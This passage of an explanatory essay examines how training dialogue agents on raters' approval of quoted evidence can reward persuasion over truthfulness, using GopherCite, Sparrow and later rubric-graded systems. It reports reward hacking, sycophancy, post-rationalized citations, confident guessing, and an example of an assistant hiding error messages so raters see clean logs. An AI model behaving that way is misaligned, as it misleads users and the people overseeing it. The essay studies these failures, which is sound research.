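# When Rewarding Plausible-Looking Evidence Trains Persuasion Instead of Truthfulness

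## How dialogue agents are trained on ratings of their evidence

A dialogue agent is a program, today almost always a large language model, that answers questions in conversation. Language models can write false statements as fluently as true ones, so developers have built agents that search the web and show a source or quotation beside the answer for readers to check. Some developers have also trained agents on people's ratings of that evidence. Paid raters read an answer with its quotation and recorded whether the quotation convinced them. Most were lay raters, meaning people without expertise in the answer's subject.

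An agent can earn a good rating by giving a true answer and quoting a passage that establishes it, but it can earn the same rating by giving a false answer and quoting a passage that only looks conclusive. Whether this training makes agents more truthful or just more persuasive therefore depends on how often raters notice the difference and how the training handles the cases they miss.

### From comparisons to a reward

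People can say which of two answers to an open question they prefer, even though no one can write a program that computes how good each answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a training signal.

Researchers first collect thousands of comparisons. They then train a separate model on them, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer as input and returns a single number, r. The number means little on its own. What counts is the gap between two answers' numbers, which predicts a rater's choice:

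P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Developers can then use the reward model in place of the raters in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the agent's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because otherwise the agent may end up repeating one high-scoring answer. In best-of-n selection, the agent writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the top one, with no change to the agent's parameters. In this basic form, nobody checks an answer against the facts at any point,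 so the only information about quality comes from the raters.

### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite is the best-documented historical case because its developers published their full instructions to raters. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022).

GopherCite passes the user's question unchanged to Google Search and retrieves the top pages. In the standard set-up, the model receives a long excerpt from one page at a time and writes a short claim, the page's title and a quotation. A constraint on the output forces the quotation to match the page word for word, so GopherCite cannot make one up. It can still pick a misleading quotation, or quote an unreliable page, because the developers did not filter such pages out.

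The researchers first showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers. Human contractors picked out the good ones, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of these. Raters then compared pairs of candidate answers to the same question. Each answer appeared with its claim in a blue box and its quotation in a grey box under the page title, without the web address. The researchers asked raters not to use Google or other outside tools, warned them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model, and told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

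For each answer the rater judged two properties:

- **Plausible.** An answer passes if it would count as "a reasonable reply to the question" in ordinary conversation. Off-topic or incoherent answers fail.
- **Supported.** "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." An answer fails if the rater needs any further information to be convinced, or happens to know that it is false.

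The rater then chose the better answer, and had to prefer one that passed both tests over one that did not. Otherwise the rater was free to choose, but was encouraged to favour answers that were helpful, quick to read and in natural English.

By this definition, an answer counts as "supported" if the evidence convinces the rater. The clause about known falsehoods excludes only those the rater already knows to be false. On an unfamiliar subject, a rater who follows the instructions perfectly will approve a false answer if the quotation is convincing enough.

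Menick and colleagues recruited raters on a crowd-work platform and accepted only people in the United Kingdom with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. They did not match raters to subject areas. In the first round, 100 recruits judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and the 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time on each type of judgment stayed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 "super raters", who supplied all the training data. This filter removes careless raters and people who misread the task, but it does little about errors that the researchers would also have made when shown the same material.

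The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting 33,242 rated pairs. It learned to predict which answer raters preferred and, as a side task, whether they had marked an answer both supported and plausible. It received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the source page, because the researchers wanted it to work from the same information as a human user. Its score therefore does not change if the next sentence on the page retracts what the quotation says.

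The researchers repeated the cycle of rating and retraining several times. They tested GopherCite on 115 questions filtered from Natural Questions, most of which call for a short fact, and 121 filtered from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations. The scores are approval rates, the share of answers that raters marked both supported and plausible.

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
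|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned only, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

The two headline figures, 80% and 67%, come from different set-ups. On Natural Questions, the top version used no reinforcement learning. The reward model picked the best of 64 answers, which raised approval by almost 30 points. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the answers more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on the same questions.

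GopherCite could also use the reward score to decide when to decline to answer. When it replied "I don't know" for scores below a threshold, and still attempted about 70% of questions, approval of its attempted answers rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

Raters did read the quotations. When the researchers paired a correct answer with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters approved it only 3.5% of the time. But the Natural Questions raters came from the same pool of super raters whose judgments had trained the reward model, so the 80% partly measures how well the system had fitted that pool. New raters judged the ELI5 answers. Both numbers measure only approval, and on a separate test of literal truth, GopherCite did no better than plain Gopher.

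### Sparrow

Six months later DeepMind applied the method to dialogue. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an agent built on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Sparrow could answer follow-up questions, write its own search queries and leave out evidence where none was needed. Its evidence was cruder than GopherCite's. The software cut out up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google returned and showed that to the rater, instead of having Sparrow select a quotation from a long page.

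Raters typically compared four replies, two with evidence and two without. Before seeing any of them, the rater said whether the agent should search. For each reply with evidence, the rater then answered "Is the response plausible (reasonable, on topic, could be true)?" and judged whether the evidence from the internet supported it. Glaese and colleagues explained support as "the evidence convinces you that the answer is correct". The question is shorter than GopherCite's definition and omits its explicit clause about answers the rater knows to be false, although a rater might well apply that clause anyway.

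Sparrow used two kinds of reward model. One predicted preferences, again with "supported and plausible" as a side task. The other estimated whether the agent had broken any of 23 rules, such as the ban on financial advice. Reinforcement learning maximised a combination of the two. Sparrow also used best-of-8 selection when answering. It generated four replies without evidence and four with evidence, then gave the user the one with the highest combined score.

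Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be supported and plausible on turns they thought needed a factual answer. This figure excludes the 16% of such turns where Sparrow showed no evidence. A version with fine-tuning and best-of-8 but no reinforcement learning reached 76%, a difference within the margin of error. A prompted model that always searched but had none of this training reached 61%.

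Sparrow's 78% can't be compared directly with GopherCite's 67%, because the questions and procedure were different. When Glaese and colleagues put both systems through GopherCite's ELI5 test, Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%. GopherCite's score was eight points lower than in the earlier paper, on a test set of the same size. With about 120 questions, that drop could be chance, or the new group of raters may have been less lenient. We can't tell which from approval rates alone.

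Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that raters often lack the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supports a statement. Raters were not asked to look up the facts for the approval score, so some of the researchers checked a small set of conversations themselves.

### Who rates cited answers now

By 2025, other language models were doing much of this rating work in place of people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces the change from WebGPT to Self-RAG (2024). WebGPT, an OpenAI system, learned from human preferences between cited answers, while Self-RAG was trained on a language model's judgments of whether a passage supports a claim.

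OpenAI's commercial deep research agent browses the web over many steps and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some training tasks had known correct answers, while open-ended ones came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a mark graded the responses. When the correct answer is known, the reward can depend directly on correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on such checkable tasks as very similar to RLHF, except that the reward model becomes optional.

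Reports of several pages rarely have one correct answer, so developers grade them against a rubric. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes the common method, in which the reward is the share of rubric items that a response satisfies, and says developers adopted it where ordinary reward models gave unreliable signals. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public description of such a system. Its agent's reward includes a separate score for citations. An AI judge checks each claim against the snippets cited for it and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It also marks whether the snippets are relevant. These two marks make up 60% of the citation score. The other 40% depends on the share of citations that point to a snippet the agent actually retrieved.

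The judge in this scheme has much the same task as GopherCite's raters, which is to assess a claim against some quoted text. A model may be more thorough than a crowd worker, but a snippet from a bad source can still fully support a false claim. The rest of the reward offers some protection. Shao and colleagues generate rubrics from a separate web search, and more than half of the items require a specific fact, compared with 22% when a model writes them without searching. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) likewise receives supporting evidence for each factual criterion, and is instructed not to reward a response for merely mentioning related topics. Agents still find shortcuts, such as copying retrieved text verbatim to raise the citation score, an example given by Shao and colleagues. Their system adds new rubric items during training to penalise such behaviour.

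Human experts contribute mostly before grading begins. Shao and colleagues note that rubric methods typically rely on experts to write and refine the criteria, although their own system automates that step.

Ordinary users still judge answers in public arenas. In Search Arena, a user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models with web search, and votes for the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report collecting 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks. They treat a vote as a personal preference, not a verdict on correctness. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties; chance agreement would be 50%. Arena (2026), which runs Search Arena, had counted 247,944 votes on 22 models by 25 February 2026, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the addition of Claude Fable 5.1 and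 GPT-6 Astra in October. These votes rank finished models and need not be used in training, but a public ranking gives developers a reason to aim for votes.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, combines user preference with correctness in its training reward to discourage plausible but wrong answers, according to PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*. In a company post that traeai reproduced, Perplexity says the resulting model already handles a significant part of its daily traffic.

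### The same problem in court

Courts also ask lay people to judge specialist claims on evidence that an interested party has selected, and they usually forbid those people to do their own research. A jury is a group of citizens who decide the disputed facts in a trial. An expert witness may give the jury opinions as well as observations because they have specialised knowledge, for example of toxicology. The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness to try to bring out errors and omissions in the testimony.

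## Plausible, supported and true are different properties

Researchers who study cited answers describe good ones as plausible, supported, verifiable, faithful, truthful or honest. These are different properties, and training that rewards one may not produce the others. For example, a juror can be convinced by an expert who is wrong, and a rater can mark a false answer as supported.

### What each word means

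A plausible answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply that could be true, which is an easy standard to meet. Menick and colleagues found that raters called around 90% of GopherCite's answers to short factual questions plausible, so its approval rate on those questions depended mostly on whether the evidence supported the answers.

An answer is supported if the rater judges that the evidence shown with it establishes the answer. An answer can be plausible without being supported, and the reverse also happens. One test question was about a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team. GopherCite correctly answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about Castleford's team. Raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported, presumably because the sentence mentions neither the county nor the river. Another question was why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. GopherCite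 replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing those words. Raters marked this answer supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

Explainability research, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, uses "plausible" differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, which is closer to what GopherCite's raters meant by "supported".

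A verifiable answer is one that a reader can check against its sources. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang require that citations fully support every statement about the outside world, and that each citation support the statement it is attached to. A statement is supported if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, ..." followed by the statement. In an audit of four commercial search engines in early 2023, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Those systems are long out of date, but the definition is still useful because it explicitly separates verifiability from factuality. Readers can see where a verifiable claim came from, but they still have to decide whether to believe the source.

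Support is a rater's judgment, while verifiability depends on the content of the source. They differ when the rater misreads the evidence or sees only a quotation that the rest of the page contradicts.

Faithfulness concerns why the model cited what it did. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite any retrieved page that agrees, producing the same text as a model that took the answer from that page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations a critical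 but unverified assumption.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article on Ledger. When a plot summary of a Batman cartoon included four words from that answer, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

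Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, by rewarding correct final answers, did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so they can rule out a large improvement but not a small one. Their test is also only a proxy for faithfulness. A citation that moves probably depended on surface wording, but one that stays might still be unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because different proxies can give different results.

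GopherCite writes its claim before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee faithfulness. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, because an unfaithful citation can still point to a page that proves a true answer.

Truthfulness depends only on the world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts a claim as true if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". Claims that hold only within a belief system, such as astrology, count as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer to every question. *TruthfulQA* therefore also scores whether an answer is informative, meaning that it offers relevant information.

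*Truthful AI* (2021) separates truthfulness from honesty with three definitions:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, because it states only what it believes. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, since an honest system with false beliefs will state them. *Truthful AI* warns that if a developer rewards honesty and also mistakenly rewards a false statement, the system can get both rewards by coming to believe the statement.

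Testing a model's honesty requires more than one answer from it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave models a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then asked neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the models consistently treated as true. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted those answers. Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A rater who sees a single answer beside a quotation cannot make this comparison. Glaese and colleagues set out to make Sparrow "correct" instead of "honest" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

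### Persuading equally well when wrong

Persuading someone means getting them to accept a claim, which is not wrong in itself, since a sound proof does the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls it rational persuasion when the evidence convinces the listener only if it holds up to their scrutiny, and manipulation when the speaker subverts honesty, transparency or the listener's autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two in practice.

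Training on ratings depends on how a feature of an answer affects approval when the answer is true and when it is false, so the dispute about intentions can be set aside here. A persuasive cue is a feature that raises approval about as much in both cases.

Suppose that half of an agent's answers are true, and that raters approve 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. The overall approval rate is 50%. Now suppose the agent learns to quote the decisive paragraph when there is one. Approval of true answers rises to 80%, approval of false ones stays at 40%, and the overall rate reaches 60%. If the agent instead learns a confident tone that adds 20 percentage points to both approval rates, the overall rate reaches 70%. The tone raises approval more, but it makes approval a worse guide to truth. Compared with 60% at the start, the share of approved answers that are true is 67% with the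 quotations and 57% with the confident tone.

*Truthful AI* offers a similar way to recognise an AI "lie" without reading the system's intentions. A system's false statements count as lies if, across versions of the same situation with different facts, what it says would closely follow its own benefit and hardly follow the facts.

Some evidence suggests that language models are about equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims. In one experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for true claims, but language models did not. In the conversations with models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who began with little confidence, while false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. A lay rater judging an unfamiliar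 subject seems more like the people with little confidence. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there is none, and these experiments tested persuasion in conversation, not the effect of training on approval.

### Six hard cases

The first three rows of the table below show GopherCite's answers to real test questions, with the published ratings for plausibility, support and truth. The "verifiable" column and the other three rows apply the definitions above. The table omits faithfulness and honesty because nobody can judge them from a single answer.

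| Claim | Plausible | Supported | Verifiable | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" | Yes | Yes | Only as a slogan | No |
| Firemen "burn" houses that contain controversial books | Yes | Yes | Only as the plot of *Fahrenheit 451* | No |
| People typically use "all" of their brain, contrary to the 10% myth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The finding of a genuine study that others failed to replicate | Yes | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
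| A claim with an accurate quote from an unreliable page | Yes | Probably | Yes | Could be either |
| "No US President was ever an AI researcher" | Yes | No | Not from one short quotation | Yes |

In the Red Bull and firemen cases, the rater could see the problem from what was on the screen. The Red Bull quotation calls the phrase a slogan, and the firemen quotation appears under the title of Ray Bradbury's novel. Raters did reject a joke when it was blatant enough. When asked about the lines on a person's palm, GopherCite answered "It means you are a heartless pig", taken almost word for word from a humorous page, and raters marked the answer neither plausible nor supported.

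A quotation from a study that later failed to replicate is harder for a rater to catch, because the quotation can be accurate, relevant and in context. Menick and colleagues give this as an example of cherry-picked evidence, because the study looks convincing to someone who does not know about the later failed replications. They add that an agent can present one side of a live controversy, or a majority opinion, as plain fact. To notice the problem in each case, the rater would need to know about something the agent left out.

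Unreliable pages cause a similar problem. A list of approved sources would only partly help, because Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and that no list would cover every claim people want to check. Their raters saw the page title but not the web address, which gave them little basis for judging whether a page was reliable. Glaese and colleagues did not study the reliability of Sparrow's sources.

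GopherCite answered the brain question well because it could quote at length from an article debunking the myth that we use only 10% of our brains. The quotation included the argument that if we needed only a tenth of our brains, most brain injuries would do no noticeable harm. A page that repeated the myth would have supplied an equally convincing-looking quotation for the answer "10%".

### GopherCite's test on literal truth

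Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth on TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' benchmark. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Its writers chose questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and dropped those that GPT-3, then a leading model, consistently got right. A human participant with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively. The best version of GPT-3 scored 58% and 21% on the same measures.

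The version of GopherCite in this test was fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, and the reward model chose the best of 16 answers. Raters who had supplied no training data assessed the answers in two exercises. In one, they saw the answer with its quotation and judged plausibility and support as usual. In the other, they saw the answer without its quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, so they could judge whether it was truthful and informative without already knowing the facts.

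| | Gopher, prompted, no evidence | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | not measured | 59.3% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |
| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |

Only 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were truthful, yet raters approved 59.3%. Even if raters approved every truthful answer, at least 36.9% of all answers were approved but untruthful, which is at least 62% of the approved answers. The false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, was therefore at least 47% on these questions.

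The scoring rule accounts for much of the fall in truthfulness from Gopher's 31.0% to GopherCite's 22.4%. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful even if it tells the user nothing useful, such as "I don't know" or an irrelevant fact. Subtracting the truthful and informative answers from all truthful ones shows that these uninformative answers made up 9.8% of Gopher's answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's. Menick and colleagues had trained GopherCite always to attempt a direct answer, so it lost nearly all the credit for uninformative ones. Truthful and informative answers rose by one percentage point.

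Among informative answers, 25.8% of Gopher's and 22.9% of GopherCite's were truthful, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of this size. So there is little sign that GopherCite's informative answers got worse, and no sign that they got better, even though it had Google Search and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of judgments about evidence. But users would have seen more falsehoods, because informative but untruthful answers rose from 61.0% of the total with Gopher to 74.7% with GopherCite.

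These figures are a poor guide to everyday questions, because the benchmark's writers looked for questions that models get wrong. When some of Sparrow's developers fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations, they judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. They rated 63% fully true, compared with 44% for a prompted model that never searched. That comparison is encouraging, but the two models differed in training and answer selection as well as in access to evidence.

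### Truths that nobody has written down

Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in the format, which requires GopherCite to attach a quotation to every answer. If no page in the search results says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, GopherCite has nothing to quote for the true answer, but it can quote the slogan for the false one. Whenever raters accepted the slogan as support, their instructions required them to prefer the false answer. The researchers write that the set-up "incentivises incorrect interpretation of the instructions".

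Many ordinary truths are hard to support with a quotation. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" from documents, an agent would have to list the occupation of every president. Another example is that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Anyone with the articles could check this by counting, but probably no page states it. Other claims follow only from several sources together, and GopherCite could show only one quotation.

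Letting the agent decline does not solve this. GopherCite used its reward score, which predicts approval, to decide when to decline. It would therefore tend to withhold a true answer that scored low because its quotation was weak, and it could give a false answer with a neat quotation.

Sparrow's format was looser, since it could reply without evidence. Glaese and colleagues counted a statement as correct, roughly, if common sense or a trustworthy source supported each of its factual claims. This standard excludes some true statements, including those that rest on statistics gathered from many sources, but they accepted that because raters could apply it. Menick and colleagues likewise suggest letting an agent argue from common sense, for example to say that drinks do not make people grow wings.

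The raters' comments suggest they could see that the Red Bull and firemen answers were not literally true. The training data had not included such cases, so the checks on rating quality had not covered them, and Menick and colleagues think that more attention to them could narrow the gap. This is reasonable for slogans and novels. The instructions already told raters to fail any answer they knew to be false, and presumably every rater knew that Red Bull does not give people wings. A few worked examples might have been enough to change those ratings.

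Clearer instructions would help much less with the failed replication or the unreliable page, where a careful rater can follow them all and still approve a false claim. For cherry-picked quotations, Menick and colleagues propose a second agent that searches for evidence against the claim, so the rater would also see the later studies.

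## The argument that approval selects for persuasion

Raters' mistakes distort an agent only if training makes convincing false answers more common. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Raters judge an answer by what the developer shows them.
2. Persuasive cues, such as a confident tone or an official-looking source, raise their approval.
3. Cues can vary independently of accuracy, and they are often cheaper to produce.
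4. Optimisation increases whatever raises approval.

The argument could lead to a weak conclusion, that approval rises faster than accuracy and becomes a worse measure of it, or a strong one, that accuracy falls. The weak conclusion can hold even while an agent becomes steadily more truthful, so evidence for one conclusion is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Judging from partial information

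Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. The rater in their model forms a belief about the hidden part and prefers whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, whatever its real value.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, a software assistant installs a graphics driver. When a command fails, the assistant can redirect the error message so it never appears in the log. If the rater takes a clean log as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide failures. They call this deceptive inflation, because the agent appears to perform better than it does. They also describe overjustification, where the agent gives up some real performance to make a better impression. An agent that buries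 a good short answer under a page of unnecessary sources would be doing this.

A competent rater can also use knowledge that the developer did not provide, as GopherCite's instructions required. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about its environment, because the rater could then work out the real value of the behaviour without watching it. They call that case unrealistic, but raters of ordinary competence still catch many errors, and a reward model may apply some of what it learned from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones. The objection therefore limits the premise to subjects the rater does not know, which is still a large area when lay people rate answers to specialist questions.

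### Cues and evidence

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that people approve flawed answers more readily when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. Most of that research is about prose without quotations. These cues might have less effect when answers include evidence, because evidence limits which false claims an agent can make look good.

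GopherCite gives this objection some support. The agent's quotations had to be genuine, and raters rejected irrelevant ones. Genuine, relevant passages are presumably easier to find for true claims than for false ones, at least on subjects that reliable pages cover well. If so, an agent that learns to find convincing quotations will also, to some extent, learn to find true answers.

How far this objection holds depends on the question. Many pages name the correct capital of Germany and few name a wrong one, but on the Red Bull question the best quotation favoured the false answer. The objection is therefore a reason to expect convincing evidence and truth to go together on many questions, but it does not remove persuasive cues. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how strong that correlation is.

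### Guessing when the agent does not know

A language model can easily adopt a confident tone, but finding the study that settles a medical question may take many searches, and sometimes no such study exists. Candidate answers may therefore differ a good deal in wording and presentation but only a little in accuracy, so selecting for approval can change how answers are presented more than how accurate they are.

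Limited capability explains why the agent does not know the answer, but not why it answers anyway. One could object that the incentive is not at fault, because if the agent cannot find the right answer, all 64 candidates may be wrong, and then no reward could pick out a true one. On this view, better search and better models would fix the problem without any change to the raters.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the guessing to the way benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of its answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining, and abstaining is never the best choice at any level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams. Web search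 does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search sometimes fails to produce a confident answer.

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and the grader deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A wrong answer loses one point when t = 0.5 and nine when t = 0.9. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

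This remedy assumes that the grader can recognise a wrong answer. On the TruthfulQA questions, raters accepted at least 47% of GopherCite's wrong answers. If raters with that false approval rate applied the rule with t = 0.5, a wrong answer would gain a point 47% of the time and lose one 53% of the time, an average loss of 0.06 points instead of one. If they also accepted every right answer, guessing would raise the agent's expected score whenever the agent was more than about 6% sure, although the instructions set the threshold at 50%.

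*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, reasoning that rewarding length and confidence will push a model towards detailed fabrications. However, Kalai and colleagues also note that post-training, including RLHF, has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote both versions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest form of Goodhart's law with a basketball team chosen on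 height alone. Height correlates with ability, but not perfectly, so the tallest candidates will not be the best team.

In machine learning the corresponding failure is reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse on what it was meant to measure. In an early example, a robot hand moved between an object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy reward, the stand-in that training optimises, "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward.

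Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although its owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. They proved that when the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, the only proxies that cannot be hacked are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that treat all policies as equal. A rating of plausibility and support is neither, so hacking it is possible in principle. The proof does not show that hacking will occur in any particular training run, and they describe their definition as conservative.

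Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, identify what determines whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They proved that best-of-n selection makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers, with the very highest counting more as n grows. A similar result holds for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, though the size of the change also depends on how mixed the original answers are. If a model almost never makes a certain mistake, optimisation has little to amplify, which gives some support to the objection about capability.

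To test the theory, researchers gave public reward models 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So optimisation can amplify a reward's bias towards agreement but does not create it, and it favours truth just as readily when the reward does.

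An increase in cues after training could have causes other than approval. Developers also train agents to follow instructions, and an agent that follows them better will produce more citations when users ask for sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) judges that invented citations are "possibly, but not proven" a product of the reward, partly because plain instruction-following could explain the same results. To test whether the reward is the cause, researchers would have to change it during training and compare the outcomes.

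This objection is weaker against best-of-n selection. The same model writes all the candidates from the same prompt, so any systematic difference between the winner and the average candidate comes from the score. But the score may favour answers that follow instructions closely.

### A model of best-of-n selection

A simple calculation shows how much each conclusion requires. Suppose that the score of a candidate answer is

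score = a·q + b·c

where q is its accuracy, c is the strength of its persuasive cues, and a and b are the weights that the score gives them. Across the candidates for a question, q and c follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with standard deviations σq and σc. Their correlation is ρ, which is positive if more accurate answers also tend to have stronger cues.

The score then follows a normal distribution too. On average, the best of n candidates beats the typical one by E(n) standard deviations of the score, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Accuracy rises along with the score in proportion to the covariance between them, which gives

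expected gain in q = E(n) × (aσq² + bρσqσc) / √(a²σq² + b²σc² + 2abρσqσc)

For n = 64, E(n) is about 2.34. If the weights are equal (a = b = 1) and cues vary twice as much as accuracy (σq = 1, σc = 2) and independently of it (ρ = 0), selection raises accuracy by about 1.05 and cues by about 4.19. If the candidates did not differ in cues, accuracy would rise by the full 2.34. The chosen answer is on average about as accurate as a candidate at the 85th percentile, when it could have been at the 99th. The developer would need several million candidates for each question to recover the lost accuracy by selecting on the same score.

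*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same split for the case where ρ is zero. The rise in the score is divided between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. Here accuracy has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so accuracy accounts for a fifth of the rise.

The next table varies only the correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Rise in score | Change in accuracy | Rise in cues |
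|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.19 | +1.77 | 4.42 |
| 0 | 5.23 | +1.05 | 4.19 |
| −0.25 | 4.68 | +0.59 | 4.10 |
| −0.5 | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 |
| −0.75 | 3.31 | −0.83 | 4.14 |

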